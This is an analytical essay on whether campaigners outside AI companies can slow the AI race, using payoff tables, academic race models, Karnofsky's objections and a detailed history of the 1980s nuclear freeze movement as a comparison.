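# How people outside AI companies can influence the governance of AI risk

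## The argument that outsiders can make a difference, and how to test it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The AI race is the competition among these companies and between the United States and China, in which each competitor fears it will lose if it slows down alone. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think future models could cause harm on a very large scale and that people might lose control of them. AI governance deals with these risks through laws, international agreements and company policies.

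Specialists do most of the work on governing AI risk, but some campaigners argue that outsiders, people who work for neither an AI company nor its regulators, can influence the outcome. They say a teacher or shop owner can explain to others why AI companies race each other, organise locally, and add to pressure that eventually leads governments to agree with one another.

### Who decides, and where an outsider can reach them

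AI companies make the most direct decisions. Within the limits of the law, they choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Outsiders have no vote in these decisions, but customers can cancel their subscriptions and protesters can make a decision embarrassing for the people who made it.

National governments can bind every company that operates on their territory, and only they can make treaties, such as the agreement on AI that Britain is proposing for November 2026. Their elected members answer to the residents of the areas they represent, who can write to them, ask for a meeting or vote for someone else.

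States and cities have less power than national governments, but they are easier to reach. American states pass their own AI laws. In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a 2026 podcast episode from the US non-profit Center for Humane Technology, one of the hosts counted 45 states that had acted on sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people. Local authorities often control permits for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, and can impose a moratorium, or temporary halt, on building them. A council member may represent only a few thousand people and meets them at open hearings. This route is vulnerable to pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules.

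Courts act only when someone brings a case. Someone harmed by a product can sue without majority support, and one expensive judgment can change how a whole industry designs its products. But courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so they are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

### The argument from clarity

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has given the best-known version of the campaigners' argument. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) distinguished the "possible" of a technology, the good it could do, from the "probable", which follows from what its makers are rewarded for. He often quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome" (interview transcript, The Singju Post). Social media could have connected people, but its companies earned money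 by holding attention, so Harris expected addiction, distraction and political division. He thinks the years since 2017 have borne him out.

This method predicts well only if the forecaster picks the right incentive, which is much easier in hindsight. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris's colleague and the center's co-founder Aza Raskin explained that profit alone gives the wrong predictions about AI companies. A company that wanted only profit would avoid copyright suits and liability for harm to children, while one that wants dominance accepts both risks. Researchers also still dispute how much of the decline in young people's mental health social media caused, so the success Harris claims for his method is less certain than he suggests.

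In AI, Harris says, the incentive is the race itself. Each new model attracts users, the users attract investors, and the investors' money buys the chips and staff needed for the next model, so a company that stops to be careful drops out of the cycle. He argues that people put up with this because they believe it is inevitable. The belief is partly self-fulfilling, since a builder who thinks someone else will build the technology anyway sees no reason to hold back. Harris asks his audience to replace "inevitable" with "difficult". His slogan is "Clarity generates agency", meaning that people who see clearly where the incentives lead gain the power to choose something else.

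The last step concerns coordination. Harris thinks it is not enough for many people to dislike where AI is heading privately. Their dislike must become what philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge: everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. In March 2026, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, Harris illustrated the idea with *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. Viewers in the United States, and later in the Soviet Union, watched the same disaster and knew that the other side had watched it too. He hopes that the documentary *The AI Doc*, released that month, will do the same for AI.

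The film is a weaker example than it looks. Harris credits it with contributing to the summit that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held in Reykjavik in October 1986, but Soviet television showed it only after the summit. The film may well have moved Reagan, and Harris says its director received a note from the White House suggesting so. But that would be an effect on one leader, which is different from common knowledge between two countries.

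Harris's other precedents are the nuclear test ban, the restraint that the United States and China have shown on editing the genes of human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He concedes that AI is much harder than any of them. The United States and China have no treaty on embryo editing, only separate domestic restrictions. The test ban of 1963 still allowed underground tests, and these continued. Besides spreading understanding, the Montreal Protocol, the most successful of the three, required its members to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries an economic reason to join.

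### A worked example with two companies

A small calculation shows when understanding would be enough. Suppose two companies each choose either to race or to pace, meaning to develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for the company choosing.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pace. A company that paces alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

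Now suppose that the managers of both companies have privately concluded that pacing is best, but each side sees only even odds that the other agrees. Pacing then has an expected value of 2 for each company and racing 2.5, so both race, though neither wants to. A public event that raises *p* from 1/2 to above 2/3 is enough to get both to pace, because only what each knows about the other needs to change. Harris has this situation in mind. It also explains his hostility to fatalism, since a company that thinks the race is inevitable has set *p* at zero.

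If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner takes a whole market or a military lead, and the other payoffs stay the same, then racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. It beats pacing by 2 − *p* whatever *p* is, so even a company that is certain its rival will pace gains by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the name comes from a thought experiment developed in the 1950s by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Both companies race even if each understands the situation perfectly and knows that the other does too.

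If racing costs a fine of *t*, pacing is better whenever *t* exceeds 2 − *p*, so a fine above 2 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. The company must expect to pay that much, so if the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine must exceed 4. A fine between 1 and 2 makes pacing better only if *p* is high enough. At 1.5, *p* must exceed 1/2, so a moderate fine and a moderate degree of trust can together make pacing the better choice when neither would alone.

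Explanation can therefore raise each company's estimate that the others will hold back. It can also change the numbers in the table, for instance by convincing a company that a race is more likely than it thought to end in disaster for the winner as well. Where a well-informed company would still gain by racing alone, somebody has to make and enforce a rule. Outsiders may still matter in that case, but they must convince legislators and voters rather than the companies.

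### Which game is the AI race?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post, quotes him and disputes the usual picture of the race, as do several academic papers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma like the first table above. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice once the chance that the other side also holds back exceeds one in nine, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also describes a trust dilemma, with a value of 5 for mutual restraint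 and 3 for racing alone.

These conclusions depend on numbers that the authors chose because they already think the danger is grave and falls on winners too. It is more useful to ask how grave the danger must be for states to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and assumes that a racer who wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The variable *C* is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be on the same scale. If the two states are level, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states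 trust each other. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps some of the benefit, so that the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold drops to about 0.8.

The model's outcome depends on how bad the states *believe* the catastrophe would be, which public explanation could influence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their states choose once and for all and that each behaves as a single rational actor, whereas a real government has elections to win. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

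Economists without that connection have found the same three-part pattern for companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, the higher the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, the firms only race. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Concealment makes restraint harder because the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A rule requiring companies to disclose what they have built could therefore help even if it did not limit their speed.

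The campaigners' own description of the prize fits the second game better than the first. Raskin told the podcast Masters of Scale, in *The race no one can win*, that whoever first automates the improvement of AI "theoretically gets a runaway lead". A competitor who believes that, and who thinks the danger is manageable, has a strong reason to race alone if it can. Harris does not claim that clarity would be enough. In the roadmap episode he said that laws will eventually be needed to bind companies that would otherwise lose by holding back. States are harder to bind this way, since no court stands above them, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They look to verification instead, which raises *p* without changing the payoffs.

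### Karnofsky's objection: many of the racers want to race

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that July, he rejected the idea that AI is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to slow down but nobody dares to. He thinks too many of the players disagree with the premise: "they don't want to slow down, they don't believe in the risks." He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. He thinks that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he would expect AI development to slow only slightly. He disclosed that he has an interest in the matter, since he works for one of the competing companies and is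 married to its president.

The worked example shows how much damage a few such players do. A company that discounts the danger might value a mutual race at 4 instead of 2, and racing alone at 5. Racing then beats pacing by 4 − 3*p*, and only a penalty above 4 is sure to make the company pace. Such players also make it harder for willing companies to pace. Suppose there are five companies and a single racer can spoil the result for the rest. If each of a company's four rivals is 90% likely to pace, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the 2/3 that the first table requires.

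There are several replies to Karnofsky's claim, some better than others. One is that industry leaders have since spoken differently. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace, and Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who soon voiced support. These statements are evidence against the strongest form of the claim. But a company commits itself to nothing by saying it would like everybody to slow down, and if it hopes its rivals will slow down, it has a motive to say so.

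A better reply is that firms may race without wanting to. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a model in which firms may keep racing even after the expected value of winning has turned negative, according to a summary of their paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. From the outside, firms that want to race look the same as firms trapped in the race. One way to tell them apart is to see how they respond to a rule that would bind all of them, because a trapped firm has a reason to welcome it.

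Karnofsky attributes part of the problem to disbelief in the risks. Beliefs can change, though probably not those of someone who knowingly accepts the gamble. He also does not reject a role for outsiders. He thinks reaching a low level of risk will require government policy, and for the meantime he recommends the example of farm animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy stopped trying to convert individuals to veganism and instead asked companies for one cheap thing, a pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge, and by his rough estimate companies have kept half of the pledges or somewhat more. His objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on explanation alone to end the race, but a much weaker one against campaigning for a law or for a specific, affordable change at a company.

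### One person's share, and the risk of doing harm

An ordinary person may accept all this and still see no reason to act, because her own contribution would be close to nothing. Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, responds by asking listeners to picture a balance with trillions of dollars of investment on one side and themselves on the other. He concludes that only a mass movement could tip it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why any one person should join, since the movement will succeed or fail whether or not she does. Some of what the organisation counts as part of the movement, such as turning off phone notifications or smiling at a baby on an aeroplane, has no evident way of influencing anyone who makes decisions about AI.

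A small boycott would barely reduce ChatGPT's subscription revenue. Harris told Hagens that ChatGPT had something like 50 million paying subscribers. At 20 dollars a month, the figure Hagens used, they bring in a billion dollars a month, and 10,000 cancellations would cut that by 0.02%. Harris replied that investors watch growth in users more closely than revenue, which is plausible, and admitted that boycotts cannot solve a problem of this kind. As evidence that they can have an effect, he cited a jump in downloads of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over military uses of AI. He put the jump at about 290% in that conversation and at about 250% in the roadmap episode, but neither figure measures how many people left a rival for good.

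One person has more influence when fewer people are competing for a decision-maker's attention. Thirty residents may be most of the room at a council hearing, while thirty subscribers are a negligible share of an AI company's customers. This favours local campaigns, although a council decides much less than a parliament or a company does.

The other worry is that pressure may work and make things worse. A rule that binds only one of two racers leaves that racer with the payoff of 0 in the table. This is the core of the complaint that a unilateral American halt would hand the lead to China. Rules can also favour the companies that already lead, since they can best afford to comply. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow among those who have raised this fear about slowing frontier AI. Harris himself warned at TED that a "Lock It Down" approach, with a few trusted firms in charge, could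 end in a dangerous concentration of power. Demands that sound safe may also backfire. In the Chicago model, limiting companies' computing power does not always help, because firms in a market with few competitors can spend more on safety when they have more resources.

Campaigning may also polarise the subject. Concern about AI is currently broad. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which used an AI agent to gather its figures, reports that 63% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. But Hagens had noticed sudden hostility to AI mostly among people on the left, though this impression came from a dozen or so conversations and proves little. Raskin's test for politicians, "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?", may rally supporters, but it leaves little room for a legislator who wants some limits and not others. A cause that becomes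 identified with one party can lose the votes it needs from the other, even if public support stays high.

### Levels of effect and tests of cause

Campaigns report many kinds of success, from a well-attended meeting to a new law, and it helps to distinguish them. Five levels of success are enough for most purposes.

| Level of effect | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention or opinion | Polls, press coverage or attendance show that more people know or care | A campaign's own impression that awareness has grown |
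| 2. Public commitment | Someone with power states openly what he or she will do | Private sympathy |
| 3. Formal proposal | A bill, ballot measure or draft agreement enters an official process | A text that only the campaign has adopted |
| 4. Binding rule in force | The rule has legal effect now | A vote that a veto cancels, or a law that starts next year |
| 5. Changed conduct | An AI company trains, tests, releases or builds differently | A promise to do so |

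Campaigns do not have to pass through the levels in order. A company can give in to protesters without any law, and a law can take effect and change nothing because everyone already complied. For a campaign about nuclear weapons, the fifth level concerns the conduct of the governments that have them.

The events of 2023 score differently depending on which outcome is counted. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, a level 1 outcome. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. This was a binding rule, at level 4, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, a commitment at level 2. No leading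 company paused training, so the letter's demand was not met at level 5.

Whether the letter caused any of this is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues write that expert warnings in 2023 "triggered rapid political action". Four tests help judge such a claim.

Timing is the first thing to check because it can rule a claim out. An effect must come after its cause, as Reykjavik came after *The Day After*, and a protest held a week before a decision has little effect on it if officials had already scheduled it. The 2023 letter passes this test, since the order and the declaration both followed within eight months.

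The size of a campaign matters relative to the other pressures on the same people. A hundred letters is a large effort when a legislator receives ten on most subjects, but may be a small one against a well-funded industry lobby. The claim that campaigning made a difference is stronger if places with more campaigning saw more change.

Decision-makers sometimes say what moved them. Their statements are valuable evidence, especially when they are specific or go against the speaker's interest. But politicians like to credit their constituents, and companies prefer not to admit that they gave in to pressure. A remark reported only by the campaign deserves less weight than one in an official record.

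Ruling out rival explanations is usually the hardest test. An accident, a warning from an insider or a lobby with its own reasons may have produced the same result without the campaign. For the government action in 2023, the obvious rival explanation is the technology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and ministers could see what these systems did. The same releases probably prompted the scientists to sign the letter, in which case the releases would have caused both the letter and the government action. The best way to separate a campaign's effect from that of a rival cause is to find a similar place that had the rival cause but no campaign, and see whether the result came anyway.

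## The nuclear freeze movement, 1980 to 1987: from town meetings to arms control

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The American campaign for it started among small peace groups and won its first votes in the towns of western Massachusetts. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for a freeze, and in December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

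Some people who want to slow AI down see this as proof that local action can lead to a global agreement. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, adapted from his 2026 book on the AI industry, that a simple demand with enough people behind it "can bend even the most powerful nations on earth". Conservatives remember the campaign less kindly. Rothman (2026) recalls in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

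### A demand that fitted on a ballot paper

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst studying for a doctorate at MIT, wrote the freeze proposal, a four-page paper titled "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The halt would preserve the rough balance between the two arsenals, and reductions could come later.

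In mid-1979, Forsberg had wanted peace groups to unite behind both a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second aim. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several of these groups were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of the Soviet Union, most Americans would agree with them. Her proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

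These choices explain why the proposal worked in town meetings, the New England form of local government in which residents debate and vote on the town's business. Earlier arms control had dealt in warhead numbers and missile ranges, which few residents felt able to judge, but anyone could have a view on whether both sides should stop. The wording also answered the obvious objection that the Russians would carry on. Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit, because a single new missile would prove a violation, whereas inspectors checking a limit would have to count every missile.

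But a freeze is fair only if the two sides are roughly equal when it starts, and in Europe they were not. In late 1977 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach western Europe. Many in NATO, the Western military alliance, saw it as a possible first-strike weapon, according to a Wilson Center publication. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe from 1983, while offering Moscow talks. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out and left the SS-20s in place. Critics stressed this imbalance, including in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, which called the freeze "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons".

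### From 62 towns to the House of Representatives

The campaign included experienced activists from the start. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, lists veterans of the civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam War, older "Ban the Bomb" activists and opponents of nuclear power. He writes that they were alarmed by events in 1979 and 1980, including the NATO decision, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and President Carter's revival of draft registration for young men.

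Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace organisations, then large interest groups, then the general public, before taking the issue into elections. But in January 1980, before the Call appeared, organisers in western Massachusetts started work on a ballot question for what they then called a "moratorium", as one of them recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*. Wittner writes that the movement's leaders were dismayed, since an early defeat might have finished the idea. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns that voted on the question approved it. Across the three state senate districts involved, 59% of voters said yes, although Reagan carried those districts on the same day. Time reported that Forsberg's booklet had attracted little attention until that vote.

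The movement held its first national conference in March 1981 and put its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast project. Activists then took the freeze resolution to every group that would vote on it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, at the time the largest political demonstration in American history. Petitions delivered to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations had more than 2.3 million signatures.

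That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, together covering about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. In December the United Nations passed two resolutions for a verifiable freeze, which Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) counts among the campaign's victories, though neither was binding. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed a freeze.

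The White House opposed the freeze movement. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and other agencies, and told its members to speak against the freeze around the country. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the freeze campaign, citing two articles in *Reader's Digest*, but the FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed it. The opposition probably had some effect on voters, since California's freeze measure passed with only about 52% of the vote, while national polls found average support of 72%.

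In May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a freeze resolution, which asked for negotiations but could not compel them. The Senate, where Republicans had the majority, defeated a similar resolution. In December 1982 Congress had refused Reagan the money to start producing the MX, a large new missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, but they noted that Congress had only held up the money. Congress released funds for the missile in May 1983, the same month as the freeze vote. Many legislators evidently found it easier to support a freeze in principle than to cancel a weapon.

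### *The Day After*

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, the film to which Tristan Harris compares *The AI Doc*, on 20 November 1983, after the freeze had won its referendums and its vote in the House. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012). The broadcast reached 46% of homes with a television and 62% of homes that had a set switched on. Part of the audience came through the movement, because a freeze activist ran much of the publicity without ABC's knowledge.

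Reagan saw the film several weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and resolved that there must never be a nuclear war. In the same entry he wrote that the country must "have a deterrent", so the film did not turn him against nuclear weapons altogether.

Researchers also tried to measure how *The Day After* affected the public. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Little else could have changed people's minds in those few hours, but the design could not detect effects that took days to appear. The surveys did not find the large shift in attitudes that many people had predicted. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before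 the film and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading picture of the film's impact. In this quasi-experiment, people chose for themselves whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers in other ways.

The two studies are compatible if the film made people think more about nuclear war without changing what they wanted done about it. Support for the freeze had little room to rise in any case. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

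The strongest evidence that the film drew attention to nuclear war comes from Gallup, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In December 1983, 24% named nuclear war, nearly four times as many as in July, making it the top answer. Lovely thinks the film probably caused the rise. But in the week of the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles also arrived in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva, so some of the rise may have come from the news. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell uses survey data to show that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film aired.

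### The freeze fails and a treaty follows

In 1984 every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Reagan then won 49 states. Polls suggest that many people who favoured the freeze voted for him anyway, which means other issues mattered more to them. The alliance with the Democrats also made the freeze look like a partisan cause, although it had passed in 1980 in districts that Reagan won. Lovely reports that Randy Kehler, who had helped to put the first freeze question on the ballot, regretted working with politicians who signed on only because they disliked Reagan.

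Press coverage declined after 1983, and the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987. The local organisations lasted longer. An activist told WGBH that the number of peace groups in the country had grown from a few hundred in the late 1970s to 5,000 by 1986, though this count came from the movement's own directory.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not give up his planned missile defence system. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered both the Soviet SS-20s and the American missiles NATO had deployed to counter them. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700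 missiles under each other's inspection.

Measured against its own demand, the campaign reached level 3 on the five-level scale, a formal proposal that passed one chamber of Congress. No freeze ever took effect. The 1987 treaty reached levels 4 and 5, since it bound both governments and changed what they did, but it eliminated only one class of weapon and did not restrict the rest of the arms race. Wittner overstates the campaign's success in saying that it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s because both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The US Navy began to deploy a new submarine missile, the Trident II, in 1990.

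### Who deserves the credit?

There are two changes to explain, and the evidence for the movement's influence is much better for the change in how the Reagan administration talked and planned in 1982 and 1983. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, said that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". McFarlane told Wittner in 1999 that they had feared the movement's effect on Congress and on the 1984 election. National security adviser William Clark wrote at the time that "the fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret". Officials have little reason to invent admissions that their opponents worried them.

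The timing fits as well. In April 1982, the month after the Vermont votes and the announcement of a freeze resolution in Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters, "I'm with you." That autumn, he accused them of being dupes of Moscow. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, reverses this order and writes that Reagan went from making the accusations to saying he was with the protesters. Reagan seems to have appealed to the public's fear of war while attacking the campaign that had organised it.

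In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner reads this as a response to protest. The mention of arms control supports him, since it was an issue largely because of the movement. But "hotter and hotter" could just as well refer to relations with Moscow, which were very bad that autumn.

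The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also concluded that protest had affected American arms control policy. A president who bargains abroad needs the support of voters and Congress, so it would be odd if a movement of this size had made no difference. But large crowds in western Europe were also protesting against the planned American missiles, as Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) points out, and allied governments had to answer to them. Reagan later recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early talks with the Russians partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in Europe, according to an article at History News Network. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Reagan committed to pursuing the talks as seriously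 as the missiles.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar weapons. In a talk at the Wilson Center, Wittner counted the administration's support for this proposal among the results of popular protest. The 1987 treaty largely follows the same bargain. Yet Reagan made the offer when the American movement was still small, four months before the Vermont town meetings and seven months before the Central Park rally, so if protest led to the zero option, it was mostly European protest.

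Some critics doubt that the offer was sincere. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion*, which defends Reagan's policy, says they suspected the administration of making proposals it expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, and according to the same piece, so did American disarmament groups.

The treaty itself is harder to credit to the movement. The freeze campaign was strongest from 1982 to 1984, when Moscow and Washington agreed on nothing important. They reached agreement after it had faded and Gorbachev had taken office, which suggests that the change of Soviet leader mattered more than American opinion. Those who credit the build-up add that Gorbachev was bargaining to remove American missiles from Europe, and that a freeze would have kept them out. On this view, a freeze would have prevented the treaty that people now cite in its favour. This is a strong argument against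 the policy, but the campaign's pressure could still have pushed Reagan towards negotiation.

Historians who credit Reagan personally say that he already hated nuclear weapons and was waiting for a Soviet leader he could deal with. His diary and his behaviour at Reykjavik are consistent with that. Wittner replies that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. Both claims can be true if Reagan disliked the weapons but also distrusted the treaties.

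Wittner also argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev. In a 1988 interview with the *Washington Post*, Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of the public and of scientists, physicians, ecologists and antiwar organisations. He often met leaders of Western peace groups and did several things they had asked for. But he was speaking to an American newspaper days before a summit, so he had good reason to flatter Western opinion. He did mention the public, but the scientists and physicians he listed were experts rather than ordinary voters. In a 2024 conference paper, Reed argues that antinuclear activists created the climate in which governments could agree on large reductions, and her account centres on scientists, doctors and researchers with professional standing. The influence of physicians' conferences on the Kremlin is easier to trace than that of Vermont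 town meetings.

Even the movement's admirers disagree about how it worked. Wittner thinks the movement and Gorbachev limited Reagan's options. Lovely thinks Reagan's change of tone gave Gorbachev the political room he needed at home. Lovely also cites Henry Maar, a historian of the campaign, who credits both leaders but concludes that "public demand and the political pressures of antinuclear activism" made the peace of the late 1980s possible. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that Reagan's historians play down the political threat he faced in 1982 and 1983, while former members of the movement have written much of its history. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race.

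Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and that of the later treaties by 5 to 15. If the treaties had a 50% chance without protest, they would have had a 55 to 65% chance with it. These are rough personal judgements by someone who spent a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests. The gap between the two ranges still seems right, since the movement probably had a substantial effect on what Reagan said and how urgently he wanted talks, and a smaller one on the treaty.

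### How far the comparison with AI goes

A freeze needed the consent of two governments, each of which owned its weapons. Companies are building frontier AI, as Harrison notes, so a campaign would have to bind several of them as well as rival governments. Congress also paid for every American missile, so it could threaten to withhold the money, as it did briefly with the MX, but frontier AI companies raise most of their money from private investors.

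Nuclear weapons could also be counted. Satellites photographed missile silos and submarine bases, and under the 1987 treaty inspectors watched missiles being destroyed. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and nobody can tell from a satellite picture what a data centre is training. Chips and data centres are easier to count than models, but limiting them would not reveal what their owners do with the capacity they already have.

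The danger was easier to explain as well. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 2023 Harrison saw no comparable warning from AI. Lovely, who wants the AI campaign to copy the freeze, concedes that the danger of nuclear war was undeniable and that people had long been organising against it. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, also brought the freeze resolution to Congress less than two years after Forsberg published it. In a comment beneath *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison wrote that an AI pause had few such allies, and that at that point protests were more likely to raise public awareness than to achieve a pause.

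A nuclear freeze would have had almost no effect on the daily lives of voters in 1982, but many of the people an AI campaign needs to persuade use AI products every day.

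## Explaining the AI race to the public: a film, a book and tests of messages

The nuclear freeze movement had the television film *The Day After*, and in 2025 and 2026 people worried about AI produced a documentary for cinemas and a book for general readers. Researchers and campaign groups also began to test which warnings about AI make people care and which lead them to act.

### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who build AI and people who fear it what kind of world his child will inherit. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes the audience half laughing and half gasping when Sam Altman of OpenAI calmly says he is not scared and is expecting a child himself.

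The film's publicity concentrates on the stakes. Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026), the distributor's page for the film, promises to show "what's at stake if we get it wrong". The longer synopsis in The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), a box-office data page, mentions "existential dangers and extraordinary promise". Neither mentions competition between companies, so people who saw only the publicity would learn that AI might be dangerous but not why companies keep building it. Tristan Harris thinks people most need to understand why they do.

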